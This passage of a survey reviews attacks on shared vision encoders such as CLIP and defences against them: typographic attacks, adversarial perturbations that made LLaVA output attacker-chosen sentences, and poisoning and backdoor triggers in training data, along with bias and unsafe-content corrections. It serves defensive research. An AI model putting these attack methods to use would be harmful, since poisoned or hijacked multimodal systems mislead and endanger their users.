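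### Disabling the heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to a small number of attention heads. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's class token after every layer, some to recognise the object and some to recognise a word added to the image. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, after heads that attend strongly to the patches containing text.

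Their defence ranks all attention heads by what share of the class token's attention to image patches falls on text. It then goes down the list, disabling each head whose removal improves accuracy on images with misleading words, and stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by one percentage point. Disabling a head sets its contribution to the class token to zero and doesn't change any weights. The procedure selected 8 of the 144 heads in a ViT-B and 29 of the 288 in a ViT-L.

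Disabling attention heads raised the ViT-L's accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading words, from 54.4% to 71.0%. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly stayed within a percentage point of the original, though the ViT-L lost 1.7 points at identifying types of aircraft. The defence also worked on a medical model derived from CLIP. Misleading labels on photos of skin lesions had cut that model's accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling heads raised it to 81.4%.

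Disabling the heads makes the model much worse at reading. In a test of recognising words in photos, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the number of candidate words. Hufe and colleagues also tried the simpler defence of running a text detector and blurring whatever it found. On images with added words, blurring gave higher accuracy than disabling heads for all five models, in one case 79.6% against 68.8%. But blurring adds a step for every image, while disabling heads does not slow the model.

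*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* improves on Dyslexify by using sparse dictionaries, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, to choose which heads to disable. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy on RTA-100 was 55.1% without a defence, 66.1% with Dyslexify and 70.8% with the new selection. As a control, disabling the same number of random late heads gave erratic results. On images with added text, it changed accuracy by an average of −5 to +8 points, depending on the model, and the best of 20 random draws gained 12 to 17 points. Disabling the selected heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points on a similar set of images. These heads seem to respond to the look of writing in general, since scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words in the smallest model.

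These successes all concern the class token. LLaVA uses the patch features, which Dyslexify does not change, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the benefit for such systems. The later work tested the idea in three vision-language models by zeroing the selected heads' output for every patch. In Gemma 3, which has a SigLIP encoder, accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by only about one point, and on the easy and medium questions, zeroing random heads worked just as well. InternVL3.5, which has a different encoder, did not improve. The patches that show the letters probably keep enough information for the language model to read them even with these heads zeroed.

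A chatbot also needs to read menus, signs and documents, so its developers would hardly want to remove the skill. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, change the image instead. Their method works even for models whose weights are private:

1. The vision-language model lists the text in the image and picks out any that could affect its answer to the question.
2. An editing step replaces that text with words unrelated to both the question and the picture. It does this twice, with different words.
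3. The model answers the question for both edited images. If the two answers agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer for the original image.

The last rule protects questions that require reading. If the answer was on a street sign, two different replacements will usually lead to two different answers, so the system keeps its original answer. In tests on 8,558 images with four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, the method corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by misleading words. It changed 0.5% to 1.1% of the correct answers to wrong ones. It needs several calls to the model for each question, which could be too slow or expensive for some uses.

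An encoder could also take instructions in words. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that a sticker naming a wrong class reduced the ImageNet accuracy of baseline models to 48.3%, and that instructing its own encoder to ignore text made it more robust. Such an encoder could still use text in an image when the task requires it. But its output depends on the instruction, so a search engine could no longer rely on one stored embedding per image for every purpose.

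### Small changes to pixels

The second fault involves adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too small for the user to notice but make a model fail. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Changing each value by one or two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 leaves the picture looking the same, but the effects on the encoder's output can add up if they all push in the same direction.

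Random noise almost never does this. Finding a harmful combination of colour values requires knowing how the output responds to each one, which anyone can calculate from CLIP's public weights. A company that uses CLIP can therefore be attacked through the encoder even if it keeps its language model and projector secret.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) reduced CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to zero by changing each colour value in the images by at most two steps. They also made LLaVA-1.5 output six sentences chosen in advance, such as a recommendation to sell one's stocks, and succeeded in all 150 attempts, using 25 images for each sentence. Someone could spread such images online and harm ordinary users who ask a chatbot about them.

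The altered images also misled a system they were not made for. OpenFlamingo is an open vision-language model with the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model and connecting layers. The researchers scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Images altered to mislead OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images altered to mislead LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. The shared encoder is the obvious explanation, since the two systems have so little else in common.

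Both systems keep the encoder frozen. PaliGemma and Qwen3-VL trained their copies of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 further, so images made with the public weights may affect them less, though this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

### Fine-tuning an encoder that still fits

The standard defence is adversarial training, which alters training images as harmfully as possible within a set limit and trains the model to handle them. TeCoA, an earlier version for CLIP, used ImageNet's labels. It made CLIP more robust but changed its outputs so much that LLaVA worked considerably worse with the new encoder. TeCoA's loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so training could change the lengths without affecting the loss. However, the projector that connects CLIP to a language model depends on those lengths.

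FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses neither labels nor the text encoder. If φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ the one in training, the loss for an image x is

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where the maximum is over all images z that differ from x by at most ε in every colour value. In each training step, a search finds an altered image whose embedding is far from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The step then changes the weights of φ to bring the two closer.

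The clean image itself is one of the allowed values of z. A low loss therefore also means that the new encoder gives nearly the same embedding as the old one for ordinary images. For a text embedding y, the researchers prove that

|cos(φ(x), y) − cos(φ₀(x), y)| ≤ 2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

so zero-shot classification and search should change little if the embeddings do. The bound says nothing about a language model, so the researchers had to test whether LLaVA would still work. They put the new encoder in place of the old one and retrained nothing else.

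One version was trained with ε set to two steps and the other with ε set to four. Fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet and used about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training.

| Test | Original CLIP | FARE, two steps | FARE, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot average, clean images | 73.1% | 67.0% | 61.1% |
| The same, changes of up to two steps | 0.0% | 43.1% | 45.9% |
| The same, changes of up to four steps | 0.0% | 20.5% | 32.4% |
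| LLaVA, questions about photos (VQAv2), clean | 74.5% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| The same, changes of up to four steps | 0.0% | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| LLaVA, text in photos (TextVQA), clean | 37.1% | 31.9% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA outputs the attacker's sentence, up to four steps | 100% | 2.0% | 0% |

The new encoder fits into the old system and almost eliminates the most dangerous attack, in which the attacker chooses the output. It is much less successful at keeping answers correct. Even with the stronger version, the system answers fewer than half as many questions correctly on altered photos as on clean ones.

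FARE also lowers accuracy on clean images, by amounts that vary widely between datasets. On ImageNet, whose photos FARE used for training, the two-step version loses less than a percentage point. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, the original encoder scores 62.6%, the two-step version 25.4% and the four-step version 18.3%. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA is more likely to be wrong about whether an object is in the picture. A developer who tested the new encoder only on ImageNet would miss most of these losses.

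FARE protects almost completely against misleading images made for the original CLIP. LLaVA with the two-step encoder scored 115.9 on images made for OpenFlamingo, as well as the original LLaVA does on clean images. But FARE's weights are public too, so attackers can also make images for it. On images made specifically for that LLaVA model, the score was 31.0. If many systems adopted the same corrected encoder, attackers would presumably target it, and the lower score would be the relevant one.

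Altered images can also weaken a chatbot's safety training, and the robust encoders reduced this effect in a preliminary test without eliminating it.

All these results are from 2024 and concern one size of CLIP in two vision-language models, so they are weak evidence about SigLIP 2 or about systems whose developers have trained the encoder much further. Schlarmann and colleagues expect that those developers could apply FARE to the encoder at the end of training with little extra computation.

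### A few altered pairs in millions

The third fault arises during training. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied how a few deliberately false image-text pairs can affect a CLIP-type model. They trained ResNet-50 versions on about three million captioned web images.

One experiment tested whether false image-text pairs in the training data could make the model assign one particular image to a wrong class chosen in advance. Three false pairs among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Another experiment tested a backdoor, in which a small visual pattern, the trigger, makes the model give a chosen label to any image that contains it. Altering 0.01% of the pairs, about 300, made the backdoor work about half the time. Comparable attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed about 1% of the training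 data.

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report an even higher success rate, 100%, with a trigger in the same share of image-text pairs, 0.01%.

Ordinary tests don't reveal the change, since none of the altered models in the 2021 study had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy. However, the trigger dominates the embedding. Two unrelated images normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in these models, but 0.78 when the trigger was added to both. A search engine or a tool for removing duplicates would probably confuse such images. Carlini and Terzis found that a new linear classifier trained on the embeddings could be unaffected even when zero-shot classification was affected. Their experiments don't show whether a trigger would survive the much longer training of a model like Qwen3-VL.

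Anyone can put images and captions on the web, and nobody checks them all before training. At one pair per second without a break, one person would need almost 13 years to check CLIP's 400 million pairs. Automatic filters remove duplicates and mismatched captions, but their developers designed them to remove noise, not to stop an attacker. Huang and colleagues also tested altered images with accurate captions, which leave no mismatch for a caption filter to detect. When 0.07% of the data was altered this way, the trigger worked 95% of the time in a ResNet-50 but only 19% in a ViT-B/16.

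*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks that manipulate a model's updates as well as those that manipulate its training data.

### Finding the pairs and training again

Defenses against poisoned data that were developed for ordinary classifiers often fail on CLIP. One looks for examples that the model learns unusually fast, because a trigger is easier to learn than a real object. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains why this fails. In contrastive training, the model learns a poisoned image's trigger and its ordinary content together, so the loss on poisoned images falls at about the same rate as on clean ones. When Huang and colleagues tried the method, it was often no better than chance.

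They had more success with a general technique for finding outliers. It starts by training a model on the suspect data and embedding all the images. It then draws a random batch and compares each image q with its k nearest neighbours o:

s(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q) / d(o)

where d is the distance from an image to its own k-th nearest neighbour. A score well above 1 means that q is in a much emptier region than its neighbours are. Images with the same trigger form a tight group far from everything else. But if only 0.01% of the data is altered, a batch of 1,024 contains one such image or none, so it has no similar image nearby and stands out.

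With a ResNet-50, this score ranked a random altered image above a random clean one at least 97% of the time for each of the ten attacks tested. With a ViT-B/16, the figure ranged from 71% to 99%. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training whichever encoder is needed.

To test the whole defence, they removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a refined version of this measure and trained a new model on the rest. Most triggers then worked less than 1% of the time, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. If 0.01% of the pairs are altered, this removes about a thousand clean pairs for every altered one. Many of those clean pairs are useless for training, such as pictures that say "this image is no longer available". But the filter may also remove a photo of a rare orchid because it has few close neighbours, and CLIP already does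 poorly on rare subjects. The models in these tests reached only about 17% accuracy on ImageNet, too low to show whether the filtering would harm a strong encoder.

The same search found a trigger that apparently nobody had planted. Very similar pictures of birthday cake candles, all with the same caption, appear 798 times in Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of about three million image-caption pairs. The researchers reconstructed a matching visual pattern from a model trained on this data. When they added it to ImageNet's test images, the model gave the cake label to 92% of them. A ResNet-50 trained on a related, larger dataset and released by OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open versions of CLIP, had the same weakness, with a rate of 99%.

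Scoring the three million pairs took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Training takes far more compute, about 100 GPU-hours for each small model, and the method needs one model to find the altered pairs and another to replace it. At the scale of SigLIP 2, training an extra model as a precaution would take a great deal of compute.

Only OpenAI and Google could clean the private data used to train CLIP and SigLIP. Outsiders can look for triggers in the released weights. Huang and colleagues did this with the OpenCLIP model, but they already had a suspicious caption to start from. FARE's main advantage is that it keeps the new encoder's vectors close to the old ones. Retraining doesn't, so a retrained encoder wouldn't fit the systems built on the old one.

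## Removing bias and unwanted content from a shared encoder

An encoder can learn harmful associations even without an attacker. Web captions contain stereotypes and descriptions of violence and pornography, and the encoder learns to match these texts with the images they usually accompany. Developers can try to correct this by changing the training data, the weights or the finished embedding.

### Two kinds of bias

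Association bias means that images of one group score higher with certain words than images of another group. To measure it for a word with embedding y, one can compare average cosine similarities over photos of two groups, A and B:

a(y) = mean of x·y over A − mean of x·y over B

If the training data are unequal, both the softmax and the sigmoid loss reward this bias. The ideal score is the pointwise mutual information of image and text, so for two photos x₁ and x₂ that differ only in the person's gender,

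t (x₁·y − x₂·y) = ln [ p(y | x₁) / p(y | x₂) ]

Suppose people are twice as likely to caption the man's photo "doctor". The right-hand side is then ln 2, or 0.69. At a temperature scale of 100, this is a difference of only 0.007 in cosine similarity, but it doubles the odds of the label "doctor" against a neutral one. A search engine ranks images by such small differences, so its top results for "doctor" could be mostly men.

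Representation bias means that a neutral query returns mostly one group. One measure is each group's share of the top results for queries that don't mention gender. Tschannen and colleagues instead start with images of random objects, such as cars, and record how often the encoder associates them with men rather than women. The bias is the distance from 50%, so an encoder that associates the images with men 85.5% of the time has a bias of 35.5%.

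### OpenAI's tests on faces

In 2021, Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 photos from FairFace, a set of faces balanced by age, gender and race. The labels included 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human categories, such as "animal" and "gorilla", and three categories related to crime, such as "thief".

| FairFace group | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
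| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The two columns rank the groups differently, and a single bias score would hide this difference. CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of images of men and 9.8% of images of women.

The choice of labels also affects bias. CLIP gave 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 a crime-related or non-human label. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3% without any change to the encoder. For people in their twenties, the figure fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%.

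A cut-off on label probability can hide an association without removing it. In photos of members of the US Congress, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator" when the cut-off was 4%. When it was 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

### Rebalancing the training data

Rebalancing changes how often each combination of group and subject occurs in the training data. Suppose a dataset has 800 captioned photos of doctors and nurses:

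| Photos of | Available | Share kept | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| Female doctors | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Female nurses | 200 | 30% | 60 |

After this step, men and women are equally common overall and in each job, and the ratio of doctors to nurses is still five to three. The step discards 60% of the photos. Balancing a real dataset also requires software to detect gender and occupation, and the software's errors affect the balance.

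For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues filtered the training data to reduce both kinds of imbalance. Representation bias in the Large model at 256 pixels fell from 35.5% to 7.3%. The filtering probably caused the drop, since the multilingual version of the first SigLIP, which was trained without it, has a bias of 37.3%.

The Base model improved less, from 35.6% to 19.4%. The first SigLIP had almost the same bias at both sizes, so size alone doesn't explain the smaller improvement. The Base model went through an extra training stage on pairs chosen by a teacher model, which may have undone some of the balance.

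The SigLIP 2 paper reports no score for association bias. Rebalancing by gender did little to reduce other inequalities. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from around the world, the largest accuracy gap between income levels was 32.0 points with SigLIP and 31.1 with SigLIP 2.

Filtering explicit images out of the training data seems to be less effective. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) tested a CLIP model trained on DataComp's dataset, which is filtered and larger than the one OpenAI used for CLIP. They used explicit captions to search a mix of explicit and harmless photos. The top result was explicit 55.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for OpenAI's CLIP. With a more varied set of disturbing images, the DataComp model did worse than OpenAI's (64.0% against 47.8%).

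### Redirecting unsafe content

Safe-CLIP changes the weights of a finished CLIP so that an unsafe input gets the embedding of a harmless version of the same scene:

1. A language model rewrites the captions of about 165,000 ordinary photos to include violence, nudity or other unwanted content.
2. An image generator draws each rewritten caption, which gives sets of four: a safe image and caption, and an unsafe image and caption.
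3. Both encoders are copied, and only the copies learn. Two losses pull unsafe images and captions towards the original embeddings of their safe counterparts.
4. Two other losses keep the embeddings of safe images and captions close to where they were.

The last step lets the new encoders fit into existing systems without retraining, much like the robust encoders from FARE.

Two successors to Safe-CLIP change the targets that unsafe inputs are moved towards and which inputs are moved. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2025) reports that many of Safe-CLIP's unsafe-safe pairs match poorly. In one pair, the unsafe half is a gun on a table next to a child, and the safe half is a cake on a table next to fruit. SafeR-CLIP instead matches each unsafe input with the most similar safe caption in the dataset.

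Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, label each generated image and caption separately. A caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and treating that picture as unsafe would teach the encoder to distort harmless images. In 47.7% of the generated pairs in their new dataset, the image, the caption or both are harmless.

They compared the three methods using explicit photos and I2P, a collection of risky prompts that people had written for image generators:

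| Encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws an unsafe image (I2P) | LLaVA writes an unsafe caption | Text search returns an explicit photo | Image search returns an unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 38.1% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 14.6% | 8.2% | 28.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The classifiers that judged the generated images had also labelled ShieldCLIP's training images, which could favour it, but a separate classifier showed a similar drop, from 24.8% to 1.8%. SafeR-CLIP's 70.3% is less certain because the result depends heavily on the test setup. The SafeR-CLIP paper reports 10.7% on photos from the same source, in a test where the original CLIP scored 94.1%.

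### Losses in accuracy and detail

Redirection damages abilities that have nothing to do with unsafe content. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues measured average zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets:

| Encoder | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on the safe pairs only | 67.3% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% |

About 7 of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP loses therefore come from fine-tuning on a small dataset, before any redirection.

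Safety fine-tuning can make an image generator follow prompts less accurately in ways that the usual quality measures miss. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examined DES, a method that fine-tunes only the text encoder. DES lowered the generator's CLIPScore slightly, from 26.5 to 25.5, and improved a standard measure of realism. But the generator's score fell from 76.3 to 71.6 on TIFA, which tests whether a picture matches the objects, quantities and colours in the prompt.

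The researchers traced this to prompt embeddings moving closer together. For B embeddings zᵢ of length one, with average z̄, they define the spread as

S = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖² = 1 − ‖z̄‖²

The second form follows from expanding the square. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value. Another method reduced it to 72% and scored only 63.1 on TIFA.

This correlation alone doesn't show that crowding causes the loss. The researchers therefore added two terms to DES, one that penalises a smaller spread and one that keeps similar prompts similar. The TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and attempts to produce unsafe images succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original generator. This is much better evidence that crowding causes the loss, and it suggests that some of the damage is avoidable.

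There is still some trade-off between redirecting unsafe content and preserving safe content. When Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues put more weight on redirection in ShieldCLIP's training, the share of unsafe images on their own prompts fell from 3.3% to 0.7%, but the images matched ordinary captions less well.

### Subtracting a direction from the embedding

A developer can also leave the encoder alone and edit its output. To reduce gender bias, for example:

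1. Embed many sentences about men and the same sentences about women.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction u. The subtraction cancels any constant modality gap.
3. Replace each image embedding x with x′ = x − (x·u)u, then scale it to length one.

The new embedding is at right angles to u, so its cosine similarity with u is zero. The operation takes very little computation, and a search engine can apply it to stored embeddings without the original images.

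Before rescaling, the edit lowers the score of any caption y by (x·u)(y·u). If x·u is 0.2 and the caption "a person with a beard" has y·u = 0.1, its score falls by 0.02. At a temperature scale of 100, that cuts the caption's odds relative to an unaffected caption by a factor of more than seven, even if the person in the image has a beard.

*ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes concepts more selectively. It writes a centred image embedding as a weighted sum of named concepts, sets the weights of the unwanted concept and its synonyms to zero, and rebuilds the embedding. Let w be the total weight removed, α the smallest similarity between a query for the unwanted concept and the removed concepts, and η the largest absolute similarity between an unrelated query and those concepts. The paper proves that the score of the query for the unwanted concept falls by at least αw, while the score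 of the unrelated query changes by at most ηw. Removal is therefore precise only if η is much smaller than α, which is unlikely for closely related concepts such as "dog" and "wolf".

ICED then fine-tunes the image encoder towards the edited embeddings. In tests on two ResNet versions of CLIP, Lin and colleagues found that several earlier methods impaired recognition of other classes, while others left the unwanted class recognisable.

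Image generators that take one vector per token need a different edit. *SafeRedir* (2026) predicts a shift for each token of an unsafe prompt, the strength of that shift, and a mask that limits it to the tokens that make the prompt unsafe.

### Whether a removed concept can come back

Subtracting a direction from the embedding doesn't change the patch features, so it doesn't affect a vision-language model that uses them. Even in the embedding, a classifier trained on clothing or hairstyle could infer gender from other directions.

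Redirection changes the encoder's layers and therefore the patch features too, but probably less thoroughly than the pooled embedding, because its losses apply to the pooled embedding. With ShieldCLIP, searches on explicit photos returned nothing unsafe in either direction, yet LLaVA wrote unsafe captions for 12.5% of such photos. This suggests that some of the explicit content survives in the patch features, although the language model may have invented details and the classifiers may have flagged harmless captions. A better test would be to train a classifier to detect explicit content from the patch features before and after the correction.

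Further training could also bring back a removed concept. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) says that unlearning should ideally produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted data. The surest way to get such a model is to retrain without those data, but outsiders don't have CLIP's training set. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) instead uses a forgetting stage and then two repair stages, which have to restore other abilities without restoring the unwanted one.

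Safe-CLIP and its successors make a small change to the original weights, replacing a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where BA has a rank of at most 16. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, B and A together have about 3% as many numbers as W₀. The encoder may therefore still retain much of what it learned about unsafe content, and ordinary fine-tuning might make that knowledge usable again. How much training this would take is an open question.

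Someone who wants the unsafe content doesn't need to recover it from a corrected encoder, because they can still download the original CLIP. A corrected encoder is useful mainly to a developer who wants to protect users.

### Why corrections spread poorly

Each system has its own copy of the encoder, so its developer has to install any correction, which is harder if that copy has been trained further. For example, according to Schechter Vera and colleagues, EmbeddingGemma 2's audio encoder is an exact, frozen copy of the one in two Gemma 4 models, while its image encoder started from Gemma 4's weights and was then trained further. A compatible correction to the audio encoder could go into all three models, but replacing EmbeddingGemma 2's image encoder with a corrected Gemma 4 encoder would lose that further training.

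Even a corrected encoder designed to fit existing systems works only in those that use the same version of the encoder. ShieldCLIP's image encoder fits the LLaVA variant in these tests, which uses CLIP's standard ViT-L/14, but not LLaVA-1.5, which uses the 336-pixel version. Stable Diffusion XL has two CLIP text encoders, so the team had to correct a second, larger one. DES's developers had released only a version of that larger encoder trained against sexual content. With DES, 3.9% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images on I2P were unsafe, compared with 16.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's.

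An encoder retrained on better data has a more basic problem. If Q is any rotation of the shared space, then

(Qx)·(Qy) = x·y

so rotating all image and text embeddings together changes neither the scores nor the loss. Two training runs can therefore learn equally good spaces that point in different directions. Comparing a new query with old image embeddings would give nearly random results.

SigLIP 2 runs in the same software as SigLIP, but a language model still has to be trained to use SigLIP 2's vectors. In their tests, Tschannen and colleagues trained the language model on 50 million examples for each encoder.

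Replacing the encoder in a small system takes a manageable amount of compute. Training LLaVA-1.5's projector took about 48 GPU-hours. An image encoder with 300 million parameters and 256 patches needs roughly 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations per image, so a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second could re-embed a million photos in about half an hour and a billion in about 18 days. A search service must still have the original photos to do this, and it must switch the index and the query encoder at the same time. Replacing the encoder in a model like Qwen3-VL, whose weights were trained together on about two trillion tokens, could take far more work.

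### One correction in several systems

Correcting a shared encoder can still avoid a lot of duplicated work, because editing an image generator directly helps only that generator. The same ShieldCLIP model made Stable Diffusion 1.4, LLaVA and image search safer, and none of them needed retraining.

New systems benefit most easily, because they have no old projector or index to replace. Developers who start from SigLIP 2, as Qwen3-VL's did, get the rebalanced encoder without extra work. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the encoder further, so its gender bias would have to be measured again to see whether it is still lower.

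There is little evidence on how often developers adopt corrected encoders. Other systems use SigLIP 2, but it is also more accurate than SigLIP, so its adoption is weak evidence of demand for less biased encoders. Developers who adopt Safe-CLIP must accept a large loss of accuracy. Late release is another obstacle to adoption. ShieldCLIP appeared in September 2026 with results for image generators from 2022 and 2023, while newer ones such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image no longer use CLIP.
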